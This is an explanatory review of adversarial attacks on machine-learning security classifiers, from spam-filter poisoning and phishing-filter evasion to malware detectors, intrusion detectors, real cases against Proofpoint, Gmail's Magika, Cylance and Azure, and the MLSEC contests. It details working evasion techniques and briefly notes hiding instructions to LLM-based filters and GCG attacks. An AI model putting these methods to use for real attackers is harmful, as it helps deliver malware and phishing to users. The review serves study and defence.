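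*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) made this side effect the purpose of an attack. The attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. The owner correctly marks them as spam and trains the filter on them, and the filter then starts to block legitimate mail. The owner may get so annoyed that he switches the filter off, which lets all the spam in. A company could also use the attack to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything or get anyone to mislabel a message.

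They tested this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The training set contained 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages, each containing about 90,000 words from online discussions, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An alert owner would probably have noticed the attack because the messages were so long. About 200 such messages contained more than six times as much text as all the genuine mail.

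Blocking one particular e-mail took much less text, but the attacker had to guess some of its words. With 30% of the words guessed correctly, 300 attack messages changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. There were only 20 targets, so this figure is rough.

As a defence, the researchers trained small filters with and without each new message and rejected any message that did too much damage. The defence caught all the dictionary-style attack messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. It couldn't detect the messages aimed at a single e-mail, because they do no visible harm until that e-mail arrives.

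### Text-attack tools and language models against phishing filters

TextAttack now provides ready-made code for much of the searching that Lowd and Meek had to program themselves. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, used it against five kinds of phishing filter. They wrote a wrapper to connect their models to TextAttack and took three of its prepared attacks, or recipes. They modified one to change only characters, and assembled a fourth attack from TextAttack's components. All four attacks misspell words or swap in similar-looking characters, so that "account" might become "acc0unt".

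The researchers ran the attacks on 498 phishing e-mails and found that the choice of recipe mattered at least as much as the choice of filter. The most effective recipe, DeepWordBug, fooled two of the filters on about 97% of the e-mails they had caught before the attack. It fooled a neural network on 69%, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on 60%, and a filter that compares each e-mail with its nearest known examples on only 21%. It needed 71 to 137 queries per e-mail on average. A more restricted recipe, which allows only one change per word and limits how many words it alters, fooled the neural network on 6% and used about 1,400 queries.

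These results are a weaker guide to real e-mail than the percentages suggest. It seems the attack was run on cleaned-up text, from which the filter's software had already removed common words, numbers and punctuation. The researchers put the successful results through the basic cleaning steps again, as would happen to a message that a spammer actually sent. One of the two most vulnerable filters then caught 85% of them, and the other caught 16%. The toolkit's own success rate was therefore far too high for the first filter.

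The training data is another weakness. The legitimate mail came from employees of the energy company Enron between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing mail dated from 2005 to 2024. A filter could therefore do well by learning to recognize Enron's office mail. The tests also didn't measure whether recipients would still trust an e-mail that claimed to be from a bank but misspelled "account".

A language model can avoid that last problem by rewriting the whole message in good English. Kulal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a spam detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. They also tested their own filters on phishing e-mails from ChatGPT and Llama, and describe the filters as resilient. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the filters and messages were different. In both tests, the language models wrote messages without any feedback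 from the filter, unlike TextAttack, which keeps changing a message until the filter accepts it.

Some newer filters are language models. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists ways an attacker might try to fool one: rephrasing the message, mixing languages, posing as someone in authority or hiding instructions to the model in the text. An attacker could do any of these by hand, without attack software.

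### Windows malware that still runs

An attacker can alter parts of a Windows program file that hardly affect how it runs, such as an old header for the DOS operating system and the gaps between sections. An attacker can also add data at the end of the file or in a new section. These alterations change what a detector reads without changing what the program does. Demetrio and his co-authors made them with SecML Malware, a library for attacking Windows malware detectors. The library also has a command-line version for people who can't program.

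The researchers first attacked neural networks that read a program as a long string of bytes. Their attack software had white-box access to the networks and used gradients to choose up to 4 kilobytes of data to add to a program. Detection rates dropped after 5 to 20 rounds of changes.

The second target was a detector made of decision trees, which has no useful gradient. The software copied pieces of harmless programs into the malware, much like adding good words to spam, and used a genetic algorithm to find the pieces that worked best. Evasion took between 10 and 500 queries, while other black-box attacks typically need tens of thousands. The added pieces made the file about 700 kilobytes larger on average.

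Limiting the software to safe changes also saved work. In an earlier attack by Anderson and colleagues, a learning agent tried changes and received a reward when one got past the detector. The agent needed thousands of queries, and its changes sometimes broke the program, so the attackers had to run each version in an isolated test environment to see if it still worked.

Demetrio and colleagues tested whether an attack on their own detector would also work against commercial products. They altered a sample of Petya, a well-known ransomware program, until the decision-tree detector accepted it. They then uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. The number of products that flagged the sample fell from 59 for the original to 40 for the altered version.

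Fooling 19 products without practising on any of them is notable, but an attacker might care more about the 40 that were not fooled. This is a single example, although the researchers cite further experiments in which the same method worked on many other malicious programs. VirusTotal is in one respect an easier test than a protected computer, where an antivirus product can also watch what a program does when it runs. The researchers present their result as a weakness of detectors that examine a file without running it.

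### The dispute over network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic for signs of an attack and alerts the network's administrators. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that most published methods of evading such systems wouldn't work in practice. The system's model classifies each connection by features such as its duration and the size of its packets. An attacker outside the network can't edit these values, and he usually doesn't know which features the model uses. Some features describe the victim's replies, which he doesn't control. Others depend on each other, so he can't choose them separately. If he alters the packets themselves, he may ruin the attack they carry.

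Unlike a spammer with a test account, an attacker trying to evade an intrusion detector gets no feedback, because the detector sends its alerts only to the network's managers. Some researchers assume that the attacker has already broken into the network and can read the alerts. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker wouldn't need to calculate gradients, because he could find what works by trial and error.

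ElShehaby and Matrawy reviewed research published since 2022 and found three approaches they consider more practical. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi added random padding to packets, which requires no knowledge of the detector but can make malicious traffic easier to detect without the attacker knowing. Debicha and colleagues trained surrogate models on network traffic and then changed only the timing, number and size of packets, all of which an attacker can control. But their method assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider far too generous.

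The third approach comes from Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*. Their attacker makes small changes to traffic and watches for indirect signs of the detector's reaction, such as slower responses, lost packets or heavier use of its processor and memory. The attacker then uses statistical tests to find which features seem to cause the reactions. In the experiment, these were connection duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second. Changing them reduced the detector's accuracy from 99.25% to 48%, and the share of attacks it caught from 97% to 44%.

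This answers the objection that the attacker can't query the detector, but it isn't obvious how an outsider would measure the detector's processor and memory use. elShehaby and Matrawy add that such measurements vary with network load and take a long time to collect, during which someone may notice. The detector's precision also fell from 97% to 48%, which may mean that it began to flag a lot of harmless traffic. If the researchers altered harmless traffic as well, they gave the attacker more control than an attacker would normally have.

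elShehaby and Matrawy also tested what happens when the owner retrains the detector every day. They used ART and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and direct control over its features, which they themselves consider unrealistic. The only restriction was that his knowledge might be a day or two old. The table shows accuracy under PGD, the gradient attack that takes many small steps.

| Detector | No attack | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
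|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The retraining data contained no examples of the attack, so the recovery came only from the change in the model. The effect is striking, but the experiment covered only three days of one public dataset, and traffic on a real network may change less from day to day. The attacker also did not try to allow for the retraining, for example by preparing inputs that fooled several versions of the model. Retraining would probably not change how well random padding works, because random padding doesn't depend on gradients.

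In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the same two researchers used ART to attack about 2,200 configurations of neural networks. Networks with fewer layers were harder to fool, and a network with 30 features was usually harder to fool than one with all 123. A network with one hidden layer and 30 features resisted the attacks better than much deeper ones trained on examples of attacks. When the attacks made the largest changes tested, they succeeded less than 30% of the time against the small network and more than half the time against the deep ones.

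Part of this advantage may not be real. The small network used ReLU, a common component whose gradient is exactly zero for negative inputs. The researchers think ReLU helped by hiding the gradient from the attack. Pintor and colleagues had shown that a missing gradient can make an attack fail even when the model is weak, so an attacker who searched without gradients might do better than these figures suggest.

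### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments tested a model by itself. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this matters for spam, because filters such as SpamAssassin use a learned model as only one part of a larger system. A message full of good words can still be rejected because it comes from a blocked address. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* likewise assumes that nothing outside the model verifies who sent an e-mail, although mail services can check this with standards such as SPF and DKIM. An attacker who gets past the model may still have to forge a sender or find a reputable account to send from, and TextAttack does not help with these tasks.

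Real attackers also get less feedback than those in most experiments. Kulal and colleagues gave their attack full access to the model, while a spammer usually sees only where his message ended up. Proofpoint's filter was an exception because it included its scores in message headers.

A surrogate model can make up for some of the missing feedback, but only if it resembles the target. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran about 13,000 tests in which the attacker had to guess how the target's owner had trained it. Attacks transferred less well when the attacker and the owner had collected their data from different places, chosen different types of model, or used different proportions of each class. The tests used photographs, for instance of cats and dogs, so the size of the effect may be different for e-mail, but a spammer also doesn't know what mail the provider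 trained its filter on. Simple ways of obscuring an image worked well in these tests, so an attacker may not need a surrogate at all.

Retraining a detector helps more when the attacker needs his method to keep working for a long time. Someone hiding inside a company's network for months has to get past every new version of the detector. A spammer who sends ten million messages in one night may not care if his good words stop working the next morning.

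The researchers mostly measured the attacker's effort in queries, changed words or added bytes. Lowd and Meek also compared the number of queries with the size of the job. They thought 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting 10 million e-mails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. The attacker's own time is harder to measure. He has to write the wrapper, work out which changes are safe, and check that the altered message or program still does its job. Once written, the software can alter thousands of messages with little extra effort, so writing it makes more sense for a large spam operation than for someone who wants to deceive one person and can rewrite the e-mail by hand.

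## Authorised attacks on products in use

Attacks on whole products have to deal with the rules, blocklists and other checks that laboratory studies usually leave out. Security researchers have attacked mail services, antivirus products and a cloud computing service. MITRE classifies most of the cases below as exercises, but that label doesn't mean the owner agreed to the attack. Google, Kaspersky and Microsoft staff attacked their employers' systems, but the makers of the Cylance antivirus product had no warning, and there is no sign that the mail security company Proofpoint did either.

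### Copying Proofpoint's spam filter

Nick Landers and Will Pearce worked for Silent Break Security, a firm that tests its clients' defences by attacking them. *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), a talk at the DerbyCon security conference, explored how people who do this work could use machine learning. They also released Proof Pudding, a program for attacking Proofpoint's mail filter. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes it as stealing sets of scored e-mails and using them to build a "copy-cat model".

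The filter wrote its scores into each message's headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. An outsider could read these scores by writing to an address that didn't exist. The filter scored the message and passed it on, and the customer's mail server returned it as undeliverable with the scores included. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) identifies these bounced messages as the source of the leak.

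In MITRE's account, each message had several scores, so the researchers used a simple correlation to pick the one that best reflected the others. This score ran from 1 to 999, and a higher score meant a safer message. They then trained a small neural network to predict the score from the words in a message, and searched the network for words with a strong effect. "Calculation" raised the score and "unsub" lowered it, presumably because spam often has an unsubscribe link. Finally, they used these findings to write malicious e-mails that the real filter gave high scores.

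Lowd and Meek had simulated this kind of attack, called a good-word attack, 14 years earlier. Their simulated spammer learned only whether each test message arrived, so he needed thousands of queries to find words that would get his spam through. Pearce and Landers had a numerical score for every message, and once they had trained the surrogate, they could test words on it without sending anything.

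They wrote the program for this one product, but its parts were ordinary: e-mail, a correlation, word counts and a standard type of neural network. MITRE's account mentions no attack toolkit and doesn't list the case under either of the ATLAS techniques for obtaining and developing tools, so anyone who counts cases under those headings will miss one of the clearest examples of a home-made tool. The code is on GitHub as moohax's *Proof-Pudding* (2019) and was last changed in April 2020.

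MITRE also runs CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, and added this one in March 2020. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* gives it a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint accepted that every version of the product was affected but disputed how much the attack could achieve. The company said the score the researchers had copied was an intermediate one, which the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that this part of the product didn't look for malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient, so a model trained on old scores wouldn't match it.

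Proofpoint advised customers to turn on a setting that rejects mail for non-existent addresses before it can bounce. It said they could also remove the scores from the headers without weakening the filter.

It is hard to tell how much this attack would have helped a real spammer. MITRE's CVE entry says only that an attacker could write e-mails that get better scores, while its ATLAS entry says the researchers' e-mails went undetected. Neither gives the number of messages sent or the share that reached an inbox. Proofpoint's defence is also incomplete, because a score the product doesn't use directly may still influence the final verdict.

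### Sending a Gmail attachment to the wrong scanner

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers got a malicious attachment through Gmail, with the Gmail team's advance permission. They did this by fooling Magika, a model that identifies a file's type from its contents and that some of them had helped create. Google had published Magika, so they didn't need to train a surrogate.

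Gmail receives too many attachments to run every malware scanner on each one. It first compares a file with the signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, Magika and some simpler checks identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDF documents or one for Windows programs.

An attacker would normally have to disguise a malicious PDF well enough to get it past the PDF scanner. But if Magika misidentifies the PDF as a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed to check PDFs. The PDF scanner never receives the file, so its quality makes no difference. The attacker only has to make Magika misidentify the file, which is easier because its designers built it to be accurate on normal files and warned that they hadn't made it resistant to attack.

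Nasr and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a published gradient attack on language models, to attack Magika. GCG suits this task because bytes, like tokens, come from a fixed list and can't be changed by tiny amounts. The new version replaces bytes already in the file, whereas the original adds text to the end of a request. It uses the gradient to find the positions that most affect Magika's output, tries different values there, keeps the change that helps the attack most, and repeats.

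Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. In a first test, the researchers let the attack change any of these bytes, even if this broke the file. They used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised, and changing five bytes was enough to make it misidentify 90% of them.

The researchers then required the file to keep working. Most formats have places where changes do no harm, such as comments in a document or the names of files in an archive. An existing program, Mitra, helped find these places, but the researchers also had to write a separate procedure for each format to make room for changes. They tested seven formats, including PDF, Word, ZIP and JavaScript. The attack fooled Magika 90% of the time with at most 13 changed bytes, and always when allowed more. Office documents needed the most changes.

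Thirteen bytes are less than 1% of what Magika reads and a far smaller part of a large file. This shows how fragile the model was, but an attacker has little reason to change so few. Nobody looks at the bytes in a PDF comment, and Nasr and colleagues point out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as useful to the attacker if it still does its damage.

### The test on Gmail itself

The 90% figure is for Magika alone. For Gmail as a whole, Nasr and colleagues report one successful demonstration, in which they sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. They had first sent test files and found that Gmail's version of Magika seemed to behave like the public one.

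The PDF also had to get past Gmail's other checks. The researchers chose one that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that it wouldn't match a known signature. They altered it so that both Magika and traditional file-type software would misidentify it. They also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it.

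Gmail delivered the message. The PDF still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the file extension. Many people would be suspicious of an attachment their computer doesn't recognise.

The researchers' account of this test omits the result for the same PDF with its ending removed and its bytes unchanged. They say Gmail would have caught the file if it had gone to the right scanner. That is plausible, but popular scanners had already missed this PDF, so the comparison would have shown more clearly how much of the success came from fooling Magika.

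Nasr and colleagues present the case as an answer to the common objection that real attackers don't bother with gradients because something easier nearly always works. They argue that the gradient attack was the easier option here, since hiding malware from a specialised scanner takes a lot of skilled work. Their argument is strongest for an attacker with many files to send, because the software can alter each one automatically, and weaker for someone with a single file, who would still have to deal with the missing ending. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could also run much the same search with random changes instead of gradients.

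### How Google hardened Magika

Google could have stopped using the public model in Gmail and trained a private one. An attacker would then have to prepare files using surrogate models and hope that they also fooled the private one. Nasr and colleagues tested how much protection this would give, assuming that the attacker had Magika's public code, similar training data and plenty of computing power.

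Retraining the same kind of model from a different random starting point gave some protection against attacks prepared on a single surrogate. Such an attack, limited to 10 bytes, succeeded 35% of the time. But an attacker can train several surrogates and look for changes that fool all of them. With enough surrogates, the attack became almost as effective as one prepared on the target itself.

The researchers had the same difficulty with other ways of making the private model different, such as changing its internal design. Having it read slightly different parts of the file worked well against a single surrogate, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates, each reading different parts, got back above 90%. He could save some of that work by sending test files to narrow down which parts the real model read. The researchers also altered the public model so that its gradients pointed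 in different directions from the private model's, but extra surrogates defeated this too.

Training the private model on altered files protected it against small changes, but failed once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for. It also reduced accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97% when the training included changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it included changes of up to 15 bytes.

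The defence that Google adopted scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before passing them to the model, which was trained on bytes scrambled with the same key. The software divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that mixes data in several rounds.

This interferes with transfer because the same change to a file can affect the surrogate and the real system differently. Suppose an attacker changes a byte from 3 to 4. With the key he used for his surrogate, the scrambled value might jump from 20 to 200, and the surrogate might then misclassify the PDF as a program. With Google's key, the value might instead fall from 90 to 15, which could have no effect on the model or the opposite effect. The attacker therefore learns little about the real system from his surrogate's gradient.

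The model can still learn to recognise files because a given block always produces the same output under a given key. For example, the standard opening of a PDF always becomes the same new pattern. More rounds of AES would hide more from the attacker but also from the model, whose accuracy fell significantly in tests with extra rounds. One round had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

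The researchers then gave the attacker 512 surrogates, each with its own key. The attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary model errors, since the model also misclassified some files when the researchers changed many bytes at random.

This result is not directly comparable with the earlier result of 90% with 13 bytes, because that attacker had the actual model. Keeping a retrained model private would have given some protection by itself. The scrambling matters because it still worked against an attacker with hundreds of surrogates, who could get around the simpler changes.

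### What the secret key protects

Google published the code for the defence, so only the key and the model trained with it need to stay secret. This is safer than relying on a secret choice of which bytes to read, because the number of sensible choices is limited and an attacker can train surrogates that cover most of them. An AES key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to cover this way.

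The defence fails if an attacker steals the private model and its key, because that gives them white-box access again. It also doesn't stop attackers from sending test files to Gmail and learning from the results. Nasr and colleagues say a large enough search of this kind could still succeed, though it would involve sending Google many suspicious attachments.

Google put the new version into Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still work there. They kept their attack code private but offered universities access. Magika remains in use, and *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) describes it as part of both Gmail and Google Drive.

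### The Cylance bypass

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the Australian security company Skylight Cyber, describes a gradient-free attack on Cylance's antivirus product, which Cylance advertised as using AI to recognise malware that nobody had seen before. Skylight found text that made the product classify almost any malicious program as harmless when added to the end of the file.

The product ran on customers' computers, so Skylight's researchers could reverse-engineer it. They turned on detailed logging, which showed a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the safest. They then wrote a small program that called the product's scoring function, so they could test files quickly without working out the whole model.

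The model used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on text inside the file. Skylight also found a list of a few dozen families of programs that the product treated as exceptions, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the product had once flagged the game by mistake, and that Cylance had then retrained the model, making it too likely to classify anything resembling the game as safe.

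Skylight bought the game, extracted its text with "strings", a common command that finds readable text in a file, and added the text to a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. The copy's score rose from −852 to 999. Skylight later cut the added text from 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes by keeping only the pieces that the model used. When it added this text several times to each of 384 malicious files, the product accepted 88.5% of them. Skylight also ran some of the altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing else in the product stopped them.

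MITRE explains differently why this worked, stating in ATLAS that the list of exceptions overrode the main model. Skylight's researchers say they considered imitating a program on the list but decided against it because they would have had to match thousands of features. They used the list only as a clue to what the main model would treat as safe.

The researchers wrote that they weren't AI experts, but they were experienced at taking software apart and getting past antivirus products. They combined a small program they had written themselves, an ordinary command and a good guess, and used no attack toolkit.

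Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called it irresponsible of Skylight to publish without telling Cylance first. Three days later, Cylance released a fix that removed the most easily manipulated features and added checks for tampering. In September, Skylight said the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it hadn't been able to check the business edition, which Cylance said was fixed.

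The two companies also disagreed about how well the attack worked. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public security warning, gives a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The difference may come from the choice of malware or how many times the testers added the text. Even at 50%, an attacker could try a few programs and use whichever got through. The center expected the fix to stop this particular text, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still allow similar attacks. It advised makers of security products to test them with CleverHans, Foolbox or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Skylight found the weakness without these toolkits, though they might well have exposed it too.

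### Kaspersky and Microsoft test their own systems

Researchers at Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, used gradients to attack a malware detector. They say the target was a network they built that was "similar to our product model", although MITRE lists it as a Kaspersky product. They trained the network on about 300 million files and set it to raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files. At that setting it detected about 60% of malware, less than the complete product.

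The researchers adapted published gradient methods to add new sections to a program without changing the existing ones. With full access to the network, the attack hid about 89% of the malicious files that the network had previously detected. Changing only the text features hid 80%. A single section meant to work on any file, as Skylight's text did on Cylance, hid only 17%. The figure rose to 25–30% when the researchers grouped the sections from their earlier attacks and made an average section for each group.

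The researchers also considered a more realistic case, in which the model ran on Kaspersky's servers. An attacker could still learn which features the model used by reverse-engineering the software on his own computer, and could get labels by scanning files. The researchers used these features and labels to train surrogate models. Attacks on the surrogates worked about as well on the original network, though they took more steps to prepare.

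These figures probably overstate the attacker's success somewhat. The network stored text as a long row of bits, and adding real text would switch on several of them. For simplicity, the researchers switched on one bit at a time, so they were partly altering numbers rather than files. They say this made almost no difference. A complete product would also have checked what a program did when it ran, and could have sent doubtful cases to a human analyst.

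Training a second network on the scores of the first didn't help much as a defence, and neither did adding random noise to the training data. Another defence flagged files whose scores varied unusually when parts of the network were switched off at random. It could catch half of the altered files, but only if it also flagged about 10% of the unaltered ones.

Microsoft's red team attacked an internal machine learning system in Azure, the company's cloud service. The system assigned each customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others, to a physical computer. The team wanted to crowd demanding virtual machines onto one physical computer to degrade service for the other customers using it.

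Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* reports that the team started with valid login details, on the assumption that a real attacker could steal some. Anyone with access could read the training data and important parts of the code that collected it. This was enough to build a rough copy of the model, which the team used to find requests that would make the system put too much on one machine. They also worked on the copy to avoid detection, since they didn't know how closely Microsoft was monitoring the real service.

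Accounts of the last step differ. MITRE says the team stole the model file and then attacked the production system. According to Dark Reading, the team used a rough copy and then requested real cloud resources from another account. In *Microsoft's AI Red Team Gloriously Leaps from Hiding*, Newman (2023) says the team attacked an offline version of the service to avoid harming customers. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the plan was sound, but weaker evidence that it worked on the live service.

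### What attacks by experts can prove

The five cases involved different degrees of permission and different kinds of target:

| System | Owner's permission | What the researchers attacked | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | No sign of any | Live filter, through a surrogate | Built |
| Gmail | Yes | Public model, then live Gmail with one PDF | Adapted from GCG |
| Cylance | No | Product installed on their own machines | Built, plus an ordinary command |
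| Kaspersky | Own staff | Network resembling the product's | Adapted from published methods |
| Azure | Own staff | Offline copy, and by some accounts the live service | Built |

None of these teams ran a downloaded attack unchanged. The Google and Kaspersky teams used published methods and could calculate gradients on the target model or a good imitation of it, but they still had to write code to keep the altered files working. The other teams wrote something small for the product they were attacking. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* and the other case records give little detail about how long the work took, and Nasr and colleagues admit that counting changed bytes doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort.

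Getting information seems to have mattered more than having a particular tool. Proofpoint's scores were in the headers, Cylance's were in a log, Google had published its model, and Microsoft's training data was open to anyone with a login. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) draws a similar lesson from a Microsoft exercise, in which ordinary measures such as access control turned out to be the most important protection for machine learning systems. *On Generative AI Security* (Schneier, 2025) lists the lessons Microsoft's red team took from testing 100 generative AI products, including "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system."

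MITRE's records include some attacks in which the researchers had less inside information. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, sent sentences to public translation services and trained a surrogate model on the translations. It then used the surrogate to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran produce vulgar words or drop sentences. MITRE's own red team trained a surrogate on public data and used it to design a printed pattern that fooled a commercial face identification service. The team had a valid account, as any paying customer would.

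These cases prove that Cylance and, on one file, Gmail can be successfully attacked. They don't show what share of products are vulnerable, because researchers rarely publish failed attacks. The people reporting the results also have something to gain, since a security company gets attention from a dramatic success and a vendor wants the problem to look small. The disputes over Proofpoint and Cylance follow that pattern.

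The researchers could also spend time on a method that might not work, and Google's team could exchange information with the people who ran Gmail. Criminals need their attacks to make money, but they don't have to explain or publish their methods, or avoid harming users.

Discovering an attack can take much more skill than repeating it. Finding the text that fooled Cylance took experienced people, but the CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could then add it to any malicious program. Kaspersky's researchers found no such shortcut for their network, so an attacker would have to run the software again for each file. Someone copying the Gmail attack would have had to do the same and also find a way to make room for changes in each file format.

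## Competitions and the tools that contestants choose

Contestants in a competition can attack the organisers' target however they like, whereas the researcher in a laboratory study decides which attack to test. Competition results therefore show which methods people turn to when they want to win. The organisers also record attempts and sometimes dates, which give a rough measure of effort. Reports of attacks on real products seldom include such a measure.

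The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) ran each year from 2019 to 2022. The security researcher Hyrum Anderson and a colleague started it as a contest in disguising malware. In 2020 and 2021, contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and could change them in any way that kept their harmful behaviour. An isolated test computer, or sandbox, checked that the altered programs still worked, and each detector a program fooled counted towards the score. From 2020, people could also enter their own detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malware and raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless files. The contest added a phishing track in 2021. According to *MLSEC 2022* (2022) by CUJO AI, the security company that co-organised the later contests, the last edition dropped malware and kept phishing.

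### Malware in a wrapper

Many contestants used methods that involve no calculation about the model. In 2019 they added meaningless data to the end of a file, inserted sections from harmless programs, or used a packer. A packer is a generic tool that compresses or encrypts a program and restores it when it runs, so a detector that only reads the file gets mostly scrambled data. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* explains that these methods were unreliable because added sections broke some of the malware and packing worked on only some samples.

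A team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil had more success with a wrapper. *Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the wrapper automatically moved a malicious program's contents into the part of a file meant for resources such as images, then added new data. The altered files fooled the contest's detectors, and fewer commercial antivirus products caught them than the originals.

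In 2020 the Federal University of Paraná team wrote a small wrapper program that carried the malware in encoded form and released it when run. They also gave the wrapper a long list of imported functions that it never used. The first encoding didn't fool every detector, so they switched to another common one, and all 50 samples got past all the detectors. Those detectors included the winning entry in the defence track, which stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack track. The team titled their paper *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*. They say they could have automated the attack by putting any malicious program inside the wrapper.

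CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) includes a small test of how such tricks fare outside the contest. One of the organisers uploaded versions of ten samples to the virus-scanning site VirusTotal:

| Version of the files | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Original malware | 79% |
| Meaningless sections added | 65% |
| Winning team's wrapper | 62% |
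| Self-extracting archive made with WinRAR | 53% |

WinRAR, an ordinary compression program, did better than the winning entry. Ten files are too few to rank the methods with confidence, and about half of the products still caught the archives. But the test suggests that an attacker could get a similar benefit without writing anything.

Researchers know that packing, which disguises a whole program, can evade malware detectors. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey of attacks on these detectors, treats packing as a separate problem because its success shows only that detectors can't read disguised files. Small, optimised changes reveal more about the model itself, but a contestant who only wants points has no reason to prefer them.

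### A gradient attack that lost

Kaspersky's team tried optimisation in the 2021 malware track. They trained a surrogate model on Ember, a public dataset that they expected the defenders to use too, and used its gradient to choose data to add to each file. The altered files fooled the surrogate and several other models the team had trained. But five of the six contest detectors caught them, and the sixth was so weak that almost any change fooled it. The team suspected that the detectors either ignored the altered features or had rules to cancel the changes. The organisers had suggested one such rule, which was to discard a file's last sections before examining it.

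The team then used another surrogate to find out which features mattered most, and made the malware resemble a harmless Windows file in those features. This would have earned about 180 points, enough for second place, but many of the altered programs no longer worked in the contest's sandbox, so the team finished sixth.

The Brazilian team won again, with 196 successful evasions from 600 queries, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021). Nobody got every sample past every detector that year. The detectors may have been hard to fool partly because they raised too many false alarms to be sold as products. Kaspersky's team found that they often flagged legitimate programs such as Notepad, and that the winning defence flagged most of the clean files the team tried.

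### The 2021 phishing track

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a task meant for people without experience of malware. Contestants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to alter the pages' code so that seven models each gave a phishing probability below 0.1. The altered pages had to look identical to the originals in a browser, and the organisers compared screenshots to check this. The models were increasingly hard to fool because the organisers limited the range of more and more features, so that extreme values no longer helped.

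Each page that fooled a model earned one point, for a maximum of 70, and ties went to the team with the fewest queries. One full set of pages used 70 queries. In the organisers' own test, testers who knew something about the models still needed about 5,000 queries to get a perfect score.

Four of the nine entrants scored 70. The dates come from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, who analysed the organisers' records:

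| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kaspersky) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 (Ryan Reeves) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Reeves, who worked alone, went through a list of popular websites until he found a page that all seven models accepted. He encoded the phishing page and hid it inside that page, with a script that rebuilt the original when the page opened. Kaspersky's two data scientists found a similar method after several failures. They first hid text from Wikipedia in the phishing page, which got it past only three models. They had seen real phishing pages concealed in odd ways, including Morse code, so they tried encoding the page. The models still flagged it, apparently because of the unusual mix of characters, so the team scattered the encoded page through an excerpt from the Bible,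 which got it past them.

Both solutions came from knowledge of web pages and some guessing about what the models measured, without gradients or a surrogate. The fourth-placed team probably used automation, judging by its query count. The last-placed entrant may also have used it, but sent 110,222 queries and scored only three points.

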